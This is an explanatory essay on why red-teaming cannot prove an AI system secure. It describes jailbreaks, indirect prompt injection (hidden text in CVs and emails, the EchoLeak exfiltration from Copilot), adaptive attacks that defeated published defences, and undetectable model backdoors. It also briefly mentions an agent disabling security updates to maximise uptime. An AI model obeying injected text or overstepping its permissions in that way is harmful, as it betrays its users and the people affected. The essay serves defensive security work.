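# What red-teaming can and cannot assure in AI security

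## Red-teaming, security boundaries and assurance

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, using people or automated attackers, to find out how it can fail. The name comes from war games. Prussian officers of the early nineteenth century fought tabletop battles with blue pieces for their own army and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the idea, and AI developers borrowed it from them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives a working definition of AI red-teaming as structured testing that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation.

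People use red-teaming both to secure AI systems and to judge whether they are secure. It is better suited to the first job than the second. A successful attack shows that the system can fail, but an unsuccessful one doesn't show whether a better attacker, or the same attacker with another week, would get through. People in computer security have long disputed how much a defender can conclude from an unsuccessful attack, and language models have revived the dispute.

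A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of test prompts, which makes them easy to compare, while a red team chooses each attack based on the result of the last one. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two methods based on the experience of Microsoft's AI red team, which was founded in 2018 and had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. Benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already thought of, but when a model gains a new ability, the harms that come with it may not be in any dataset. For instance, to learn whether a persuasive model could run a scam, the team connected one to speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated scam caller. Findings of this kind can later be added to a benchmark.

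AI red-teaming more closely resembles penetration testing, a term used loosely in ordinary computing. In *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, Schneier applies it to everything from breaking into a network to show it can be done, to checking software version numbers and inferring the weaknesses. AI red-teaming includes some of this work. One Microsoft operation found that a video-processing AI product used an outdated media component, through which an attacker could have reached internal resources. The flaw had nothing to do with the model, and the product team fixed it by updating and isolating the component.

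Flaws in the model itself are harder to diagnose. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers can usually reproduce a traditional vulnerability, explain it and rate its severity. When a prompt draws a harmful response from a model, testers may not know how often the same prompt would do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work too. A team with a list of successful prompts therefore knows much less about what to fix than a programmer who understands a flaw in conventional code.

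### Agents, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or browsing the web. An assistant that reads a message asking "lunch on Friday?" and adds the lunch to a calendar is an agent.

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a developer has trained a chatbot never to reveal film endings, a user who gets it to reveal one by calling the request a quiz has jailbroken it.

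In a prompt injection, text that the model reads makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text, as when someone asks a translation app for a poem about cheese and gets the poem instead of a translation. It is indirect when the text is in third-party content. For example, a recipe page includes a line telling AI tools to compliment the cook's cat, and a visitor's AI-generated summary then praises the cat.

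Bullwinkel and colleagues call indirect prompt injection "cross-prompt injection", and they classify one jailbreak, carried out through text placed on an image, as prompt injection. Keeping jailbreaks and prompt injection distinct helps the defender identify the attacker. In a jailbreak the user attacks the developer's rules, whereas in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim. The attacker may never access the system directly and only needs a way to place untrusted content (text or files that someone other than the user or developer may have written) where the model will process it. If the model processes incoming email, anyone with an email account can do this. In an example from the Microsoft paper, a scammer sends a message with hidden text, and an assistant that summarises the inbox then shows its user a malicious link.

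Injected instructions can have worse consequences in an agent because they can make it take actions as well as produce text. One of Microsoft's red-teaming operations extracted private user data by combining injected text with a product's ability to run code. Testing the model alone would have missed this, which supports Majumdar and colleagues' criticism that most AI red-teaming tests only the model and neglects the system around it.

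### Why a prompt is not a security boundary

A security boundary is a limit that a mechanism enforces for every input, regardless of what the attacker tries or the model decides. Databases provide a good example, while language models lack such a boundary. David C compares the two in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

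SQL is the language applications use to send commands to databases. If a shop's website looks up orders by customer name, a careless programmer might insert whatever the customer types directly into an SQL command. An attacker can then type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database may run it, letting the attacker read or alter the entire database. This attack is called SQL injection, and security professionals have known about it for nearly thirty years.

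Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command in advance and leaves a blank for the customer's name. The database takes the command's structure only from the programmer's text and treats whatever is entered in the blank as a value to look up. If a customer enters "delete all orders", the database searches for a person with that name. This protection comes from how the database processes the query, so it also works against inputs the programmer did not foresee and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

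A language model has no such blank. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. In David C's example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then supplies the CV. The model processes the instruction and the CV in the same way, as parts of one sequence. If the CV contains hidden text calling for the candidate's approval, nothing in this process prevents the model from acting on it.

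Developers can train a model to prioritise their own instructions, mark the CV as data, or run a detector over it first, and all of these help. David C describes them as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not itself make one. Adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change the attack until it works, have broken many published defences of this sort.

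The claim concerns current language models, and it may not apply to a future design that processes instructions and data through truly separate routes. For current models, David C first says it is very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated, but later states without qualification that no product can fully mitigate it and that some risk will remain. Bullwinkel and colleagues reach a similar position by citing a theoretical result that if a model has any probability above zero of producing some output, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. This result rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that attacks must be common, because it does not establish how long an attacker would have to search for the prompt.

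The two sources disagree about how common prompt injection will remain. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect it to follow the course of the buffer overflow, an older flaw in which oversized input overwrites a program's memory. Layered defences have made buffer overflows much rarer but have not eliminated them. David C is more pessimistic, and draws the comparison with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and became rare once safer methods were the default. Developers are now building language models into most applications, but they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt. The disagreement matters for forecasting losses but matters less for designing a system today, since neither source would let the model serve as the security boundary.

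David C proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who lacks them. For example, an office printing service can write to any folder, but a clerk cannot open the payroll folder. The clerk asks the service to save its print log under the name of the payroll file. The service has permission to write there, so it overwrites the payroll file. Every permission check passes because the service uses its own authority to carry out the clerk's request.

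Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as the printing service, by making it check what the person behind each request is allowed to do. A language model is harder to repair because it predicts from a single sequence that already mixes the user's wishes with a stranger's text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, the designer should assume that somebody will eventually confuse the model and should limit the damage, chiefly with deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model. If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

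### Penetrate and patch

Computer-security specialists had a version of this argument half a century ago, as the security engineer Roger Schell recounts in Muehlhauser's interview *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014). In his account, the US military wanted in the late 1960s to put secret and unclassified work on the same computers, shared by users with different clearances. The usual way to secure such a machine was to have experts break in, repair the holes they found, and declare the result safe. Critics called this "penetrate and patch". Its failure helped prompt an official report in 1970, known as the Ware Report, which defined the problem but did not solve it, and a 1972 Air Force study that proposed a solution.

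Anderson's 1972 *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* doubted the value of "tiger teams", the red teams of the day. Their results depended heavily on who was on the team, and repairing the flaws they found gave no assurance that they had found them all. If a team failed to break in, one could conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown". The panel knew of no tiger team that had failed.

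Anderson recommended a reference monitor instead of penetration testing. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data against a list of what its user may do. It must be tamper-proof, invoked every time, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A commercial operating system that the panel examined had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis, and much of it ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended. These requirements are still a fair test of any proposed security boundary, and a language model with billions of parameters fails the size requirement.

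Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, reported that in every evaluation he took part in, the tiger team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. One of the systems was Multics, the best-designed the team had met. Its manufacturer, Honeywell, corrected all the implementation flaws that the team reported, but the team broke into the new version through a flaw that the corrections had created. Schell drew two lessons that also apply to AI. New attackers tend to find new holes even after earlier teams have found all they could, and the designer must find every hole while an attacker needs only one. He worried most that a tiger team would one day fail to break in, because people would then find it plausible to call the system secure.

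Anderson and Schell are not independent sources, because Schell managed the 1972 study for the Air Force. In 1979 he wrote as an advocate of the security kernel, a small protected core built on the reference monitor idea, whose development the Air Force had recently cancelled. He argued that mathematicians could prove the kernel's design safe against every possible program. But such a proof protects a machine only if the code matches the design, and in Muehlhauser's interview Schell still listed methods for establishing that match among the remaining hard problems.

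Others valued penetration testing more highly. Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, broke into a major multi-user operating system and called such testing a cost-effective tool while designs like the security kernel were unavailable. Schneier also rejects the view that penetration testing is a waste of money. Yet the criticism of penetrate and patch as a route to security has lasted. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) describes penetrating and patching as, in most cases, an unending task.

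The same reasoning applies to testing in general. Dijkstra (1972) wrote in *The Humble Programmer* that testing can very effectively show that a program has bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He wanted programmers to construct a proof of correctness together with the program. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception. If a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them amounts to a proof.

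Testers cannot try every possible prompt on a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible prompts of just ten tokens. Running them all at a billion billion prompts a second would take more than 200 billion times the age of the universe, and an input such as a CV is far longer than ten tokens. Even trying every prompt once would not be enough, because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different occasions.

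### Finding risk, reducing it and vouching for a system

Much of the disagreement over red-teaming goes away when its uses are considered separately. It is excellent for finding risks. A single working attack proves that the system can fail in that way, regardless of how many other attacks the team tried. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams develop the mitigations.

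Reducing risk takes that second step. In a break-fix cycle, a red team attacks, developers repair what it found, and the red team attacks again. Microsoft used such cycles in the safety training of its Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim in economic terms, as making an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. Achieving this helps even if vulnerabilities remain, because many attackers will give up or go elsewhere. It takes measurement to tell whether a given round of repairs achieved this aim, and the Multics episode is a reason to attack the repairs as well.

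To vouch for a system is to claim that something will not happen. A red team that found nothing shows only that its members did not make it happen with the time and access they had. An assurance case, which is a written argument that a system is secure enough for a stated use, has to link each claim to evidence strong enough to support it. For example, a thousand failed email attacks are weak evidence that no incoming email can make an assistant transfer money. The claim is much better supported if the assistant holds no credentials for the payment system and separate software rejects any payment request it sends. A red team can then attack the credentials and the rejection rule, which are better targets because they are small enough for someone to check in full.

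## Why passing a red-team test does not rule out attack

A red team that fails to break a system has not shown that the system is secure. Although one failure proves a system insecure, Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can prove it secure, because security is a claim about the future. For example, Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but an attacker could still guess it tomorrow.

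Herley worried mainly that the same asymmetry leads defenders to accumulate precautions they have no way to discard. If no observation can show that a system is secure, then no observation can refute someone who insists that it needs another precaution. So a search that finds no hole should not count as evidence of a hidden one either.

### Claims about every input

A security boundary needs a claim that holds for every input. Testing every possible prompt is infeasible, so the claim has to rest on how the mechanism works. If ordinary software rejects every message that an email assistant addresses outside the company, a programmer can read the code and confirm that nothing written in an incoming email changes the outcome. The conclusion still depends on assumptions, such as the assistant having no other way to send data out. Herley points out that a wrong assumption about what attackers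 cannot do is at least exposed when an attacker does it.

Defining which inputs a security claim about a language model should cover is hard. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares today's research with earlier work on image classifiers. In that work, researchers usually allowed the attacker to change each pixel only slightly, such as by 8 steps on a scale of 255. This limit gave defenders a precise set of inputs to reason about, and for some defences they could prove results covering the whole set. Text has no comparable limit, since any input could draw out the forbidden behaviour. Even the restricted image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

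An attacker can also choose an attack after the defense is in place. Suppose one email in ten million would make an AI assistant that reads email leak a confidential file. Ordinary correspondence would almost never contain that email, and a test on randomly chosen emails would probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Statistics can bound how often attacks like the tested ones succeed, but that bound does not apply to an attacker, who does not pick attacks at random from the tester's collection.

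### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

A defence that stops the attacks used to test it can still fail against attacks adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

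The defences belong to four families:

- **Prompting** adds instructions around the untrusted content. Spotlighting marks parts of the text with special delimiters, so that the model can tell what to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. RPO uses an optimisation procedure to find wording that blocks jailbreaks.
- **Training** exposes the model to examples of attacks in the hope that it will resist new ones. The study tested Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
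- **Filtering** puts a separate detector before or after the model. The four detectors were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- **Secret knowledge** relies on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the instruction must have come from the content.

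Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. Each kind proposes attacks, scores the results, keeps the promising candidates, revises them and repeats. The gradient-based attacker uses the target model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model trained on its own successes and failures. It gets five attempts in a session and 32 sessions for each case. The search attacker keeps a pool of candidate attacks and has a language model rewrite the best ones, with a limit of 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

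The researchers tested each defence only against the attacks they thought most promising. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent working with email, travel bookings and chat, to compare the search attacker with the benchmark's own fixed attack template. The table gives results for two of the four models they tested. Success is the share of scenarios in which an attack worked. For the search attacker, a scenario counted as a success if at least one attack worked within the query limit. The last column gives the share of user tasks that the agent completed.

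| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
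| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show that a fixed test can mislead. Every defence got a perfect score against the fixed template, and so did the model with no defence, but the search attacker succeeded in between 47% and 81% of scenarios. The gap was widest when the team added Spotlighting to a model already trained to resist injection, where the fixed template succeeded in 1% of scenarios and the search attacker in 99%.

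Training models against known attacks did little better. Attackers had a reported 2% success rate against MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, but the search attacker reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and in 98% of cases against RPO. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, which have become meaningfully robust only when new attacks were generated during training, and only to the kinds of attack used in that training.

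PIGuard resisted attacks best among the detectors, but it cut the share of user tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%, which limits its value. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one useful layer of defense because detectors stop unsophisticated attackers.

The secret-knowledge defences also failed, and keeping MELON's design secret helped only a little. Against MELON on one model, the search attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowing that the defence existed, because some of its candidates happened to trigger the harmful action only in the real run. Given a full description of MELON, it succeeded in 95%.

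In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search attacker succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, against a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search attacker did.

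In one challenge, 11.1% of attack submissions worked against an undefended Gemini model, and 0.4% worked once the MELON defense was in place. That is a large improvement per attempt, but about one in every 250 submissions still succeeded, and an attacker may need only one success.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical evaluation can never prove a defence robust. Even when every attack fails, the evaluation has only "fail[ed] to prove that the defense is broken". Evaluators should therefore try as hard as possible to break the defence, since surviving a weak test gives little reason for confidence. Withstanding a strong attack is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because a different attack may still work.

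The study's rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed between them. The study also excluded designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted content, which suit fewer tasks. In most of the study's scenarios, an attack on such a design is bound to fail because the content arrives too late to change which actions the agent takes. The study is therefore evidence against defences that depend on a model's judgement, but not against controls whose protection comes from the system's design.

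A separate team, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), had reached a similar result a few months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight agent defences they examined, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

### What changes after the first attempt

The gap between a fixed attack and an adaptive one could arise because the adaptive attacker makes more attempts, because it learns from them, or both. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, separates the two causes.

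The benchmark has 21 scenarios. In one, the attacker tries to get a password from the defending model. In another, it tries to get a rejected paper accepted by forging a change to a reviewer's score. Each contest ends when the attacker succeeds or after 15 rounds. The attacker remembers earlier rounds and sees the defender's replies, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds, like an assistant that processes each email separately. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

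After one round, attackers had won 0% of contests against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the figures were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Jain and colleagues set a limit of 15 rounds to save computing, and the success rate was still rising at that point, so even the 15-round figures depend on the limit they chose.

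To test whether extra attempts alone explained the increase, the researchers removed the attacker's memory in three of the scenarios. With memory, the attacker won 13 of 36 contests. Without it, but still with 15 attempts, it won none. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance, so in these scenarios the attacker won by learning from its failures.

The researchers also saved the attack inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed each sequence three times against each model. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, and in 12% against the other two. A model can therefore look safe when tested with attacks collected on another model, even though it has different weaknesses.

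The models had different weaknesses. In the first set of contests, attackers got the password from Opus in 9 of 15 attempts, but from GPT-5.4 and Gemini in only 1 of 15 each. Gemini accepted the forged reviewer score in 8 of 15 attempts, and the other two never did. Larger follow-ups confirmed both patterns. A developer who knew only that Opus had the lowest overall rate of successful attacks might have chosen it to protect a password, the task where it was weakest.

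A simple fix had equally uneven results. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to prefer its main task when later text contradicted it. Across six scenarios, attackers' wins fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. They fell from 13 of 45 to none in the forged-score scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. The researchers caution against treating zero wins in so small a sample as a guarantee.

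These results come from text alone, since the models had no real tools, and the attacking models sometimes refused to attack, which human red-teamers would not do. Most of the benchmark also favoured the attacker in one respect, because the defender had no memory of earlier rounds and so could not connect one suspicious message to the next. In a further test where the defender kept that memory, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% of contests to 31%.

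### Short prompts for rare behaviour

Experiments leave open the possibility that better training will eventually make bad behaviour too rare to matter. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to doubt this. Microsoft's red team cites its theoretical result to support the view that some prompt will always work.

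They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes the weights because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever source was more likely to have written it. A prompt that reads like the bad source's writing increases that source's weight.

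A second quantity, β, measures how easily the two sources can be told apart. Each sentence drawn from the bad source multiplies the odds in its favour by a factor of at least e^β on average. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and prove that some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of the bad source's level, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

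Suppose the bad source has a weight of one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.01. The formula gives 5.3, so a prompt of six sentences is enough. If further training makes the bad source a thousand times rarer, the formula gives 6.7, so the attacker needs seven. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so even a large improvement in ordinary behaviour means the attacker needs only about one more sentence. Choosing the best-behaved of several responses also lengthens the required prompt only logarithmically.

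The paper's summary refers to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the proof requires more. The bad behaviour must come from a distinct source within the model, and that source must remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes and stay bad whatever the prompt. The model's weights must also stay fixed during use. Behaviour that appears only as random noise might not meet these conditions, and nobody can separate a real model into these sources to check.

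Such a prompt may exist without an attacker being able to find it. The proof constructs the prompt by sampling from the bad source, which an attacker cannot extract. Wolf and colleagues therefore trained a version of Llama 2, an openly available model, to show bad behaviour and used its text as a substitute. Given this text, the safety-trained original began to show the bad behaviour within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. They tested attitudes such as disagreeableness on a model that is now old, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how current products behave.

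The theorem also applies only to the model, not to a system that caps the length of inputs or to software that refuses a payment regardless of what the model writes.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A good enough search might find the prompts that Wolf and colleagues describe. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical search can find some backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that let anyone who knows the secret control a model's output.

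In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company dishonestly keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to change a few insignificant digits of an application so that the classifier approves it. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back, finds it accurate, and starts using it.

The paper's first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers give different outputs. More testing does not help, nor does seeing examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, because the tester cannot use them to make new ones.

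That construction defeats a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A second construction works even against a tester who has the complete model and its training data. The dishonest company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. To tell the result from an honestly trained model, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one based on a technique called random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer.

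Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers when used honestly, but allows an undetectable backdoor. A dishonest trainer could use it to produce a classifier that someone with the backdoor key can fool on every input. No efficient test could distinguish this classifier from a robust one, so passing such a test would not certify that a classifier is robust.

The proofs assume that the trainer is malicious, that the tester has realistic computing power, and that standard cryptography is secure. They apply to classifiers, and the stronger result does not cover large language models. They give no reason to think that any particular commercial model has a backdoor, but a buyer who does not trust the supplier cannot rule one out by testing.

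Goldwasser and colleagues therefore look for protections that do not depend on detection. The client could supply the random numbers and require proof that the supplier followed the training method, but this works only when the supplier provides computing power and not expertise. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the client knows how large the hidden changes might be. Further training is less promising because signature-type backdoors can survive it. A bank can also limit the damage from outside the model by having ordinary software send every loan above a certain amount to a human officer. This limit applies whether or not the classifier has a backdoor.

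### Were the attackers unrealistically strong?

The proofs describe what is possible in principle, so the practical case depends mostly on the experiments. A sceptic can object that Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers too much access. The automated attackers could query the target hundreds of times, and in the tests of filters they received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The human participants watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. A stranger who emails a company's assistant usually sees none of this information, and the company may block the sender after a few suspicious messages.

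Nasr and colleagues reply that they tested whether each defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. Since the nineteenth century, security researchers have assumed that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power, so that a good result reflects a strong defence rather than a weak test. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on limits to the attacker's computing power, as cryptography does, if breaking it would take more than current technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day does not meet that condition.

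Their data also suggest that the budgets were less excessive than the objection implies. Where the search attacker succeeded on AgentDojo, the median number of queries before its first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Its success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. The human participants did not know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. An attacker who cannot watch a victim's assistant may be able to buy the same product and practise on it. In the replay experiment by Jain and colleagues, recorded attacks worked again in two-thirds of trials on the same model, which suggests that attacks practised this way would often work on the victim's assistant.

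The objection is stronger when the question is how likely an attack is. Rando and colleagues consider the view that layers of protection may be enough even if they only lower the probability of failure. They agree that such layers have clearly protected users and that newer models may well be harder to attack. But they worry that developers often keep the layers secret, which prevents outsiders from testing them properly, and that progress against typical attacks has brought little progress against the worst ones. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both this paper and the 12-defence study, so the two are not independent opinions.

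Whether an attack budget is realistic depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Few people would spend a week of computing to manipulate an assistant that recommends films, but doing so may be worthwhile if the assistant can approve a large payment.

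## Deciding what the system must never do

Securing an AI system starts before anyone attacks it, with a decision about which outcomes would be unacceptable. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to begin with the harm an attack could cause and work backwards to how an attacker could cause it. They think this is more likely to produce findings that matter in practice than beginning with attack techniques. The possible harm depends largely on where the model is used. The same language model could help a novelist or summarise patient records, and a failure with the records would be far worse.

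Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* similarly advises developers to "start with assets, not attacks", where an asset is anything worth protecting. Customer data is an obvious example, but Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets, such as users' trust in the system's output. It also advises teams to decide early which actions the system should never take, because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit.

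### What an email assistant can read, change and send

Suppose a company that sells machine parts wants an AI assistant to handle email from its customers and suppliers. The assistant can read the inbox, search the company's shared files, and draft and send replies. When a customer asks where an order is, the assistant looks up the delivery schedule and answers.

Anyone with an email account can get text to this assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an assistant has the same access as its user, so its users have little reason to attack it. But an outsider could gain a lot by extracting confidential information, sending messages in the user's name, or hiding messages the user needs to see.

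The company should first list everything the assistant's permissions allow it to read, change and send, which may go well beyond the features the company plans to use. For example, a mail system might not let the assistant file messages in folders without also letting it delete them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. One of its examples is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

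Read access can also expose more than it seems to. The shared files may include salary lists stored there years ago. The inbox may receive password-reset links for other services, so an attacker who controls the assistant might take over those accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports advice from August 2026 to count an agent's keys and logged-in sessions as part of its "blast radius", everything a failure could damage.

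A system can send data out without sending an email, which is easy to overlook. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. An outsider sent an employee one email. When the employee later used Copilot, its answer contained internal data in a form that made the employee's software send the data to the attacker while displaying the answer. Nobody had to click on anything. The attack got past Copilot's detector for injected instructions, its filter for external links and its restrictions on which sites its pages could contact.

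Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, fixed it and reported no known use of it against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that arose when a user connected it to Gmail. The data left from the provider's servers, so the victim's monitoring might not have detected it.

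In both cases each component did something ordinary, such as receiving mail, retrieving documents or opening a web address. The company therefore needs to consider its assistant's capabilities together. For this, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with unacceptable losses and traces how interactions between a system's parts could cause them.

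### Assuming that the attacker chooses the output

Once the list is complete, the company should assume that the model will output whatever an attacker wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that if a language model receives untrusted input, one must assume that it will produce arbitrary output, and that it will reveal any private information in the input. David C extends this rule to tools, writing that the impact of a prompt injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. For the email assistant, the company would imagine giving a stranger access to its search and send functions.

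The rule is meant to show which losses only the model's judgement prevents. It does not predict what will usually happen, since most emails contain no attack and a well-trained model resists many of those that do.

Taken literally, David C's version overstates the danger in one respect. A stranger using the search box would see the results, but a stranger who manipulates the assistant by email learns nothing unless the results have some route back to the sender. Closing every such route would make the search tool much less dangerous, although EchoLeak shows how easily a designer can overlook one.

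The table applies the rule to the email assistant.

| Asset | Capability | Worst case | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential files and emails | Search, read, send | Staff records and price lists reach an outsider | The company and the staff concerned |
| Customers' trust in the company's emails | Send | A customer pays an invoice into a fraudster's account | The customer, and the company if it refunds the money |
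| Colleagues' trust in internal emails | Send | A colleague approves a fraudulent request | The company |
| Incoming messages | Move, delete | A safety complaint disappears before anyone reads it | The customer, and others who use the same part |
| Accounts registered to the inbox | Read, send | An outsider takes over the company's account with a supplier | The company and the supplier |
| The employee's understanding of the inbox | Summarise | The employee acts on a false summary | Whoever the action affects |

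The last column matters because the people who bear a loss may have had no say in the decision. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, includes "affected entities" among its stakeholders, and these may never use the system. Yet it lets the organisation running the system choose controls to suit its own tolerance for risk. That tolerance is a reasonable guide for losses the organisation will bear itself, but a poor one for losses its customers will bear.

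Some of these losses could also happen without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that might disable security updates to avoid restarts because it was told to maximise a system's uptime. Similarly, an email assistant told to keep the inbox tidy might delete the safety complaint. If the assistant has no permission to delete messages, the company is protected against both the accident and the attack.

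### "Never" claims and "rare" claims

For each worst case, the company can now decide whether the outcome must never happen or need only be rare. No number of failed attacks can establish that an outcome will never happen, so that claim needs a security boundary. Tests can partly support a claim that the outcome is rare, provided the company specifies how rare it must be and what kind of attacker it assumes.

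The choice of what to forbid should depend mainly on how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone could undo it. An employee can correct a wrong delivery date that the assistant gave a customer, but nobody can recall leaked staff records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

Risk managers have traditionally ranked risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, which can make a disaster look minor if it seems improbable. Microsoft would instead let impact determine the priority and likelihood determine the kind of response. It argues that behaviour occurring once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. This argument is weaker for the parts company. If it receives 2,000 emails a day, the same behaviour would occur by chance about once in 500 days. That figure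 doesn't account for an attacker who triggers the behaviour deliberately.

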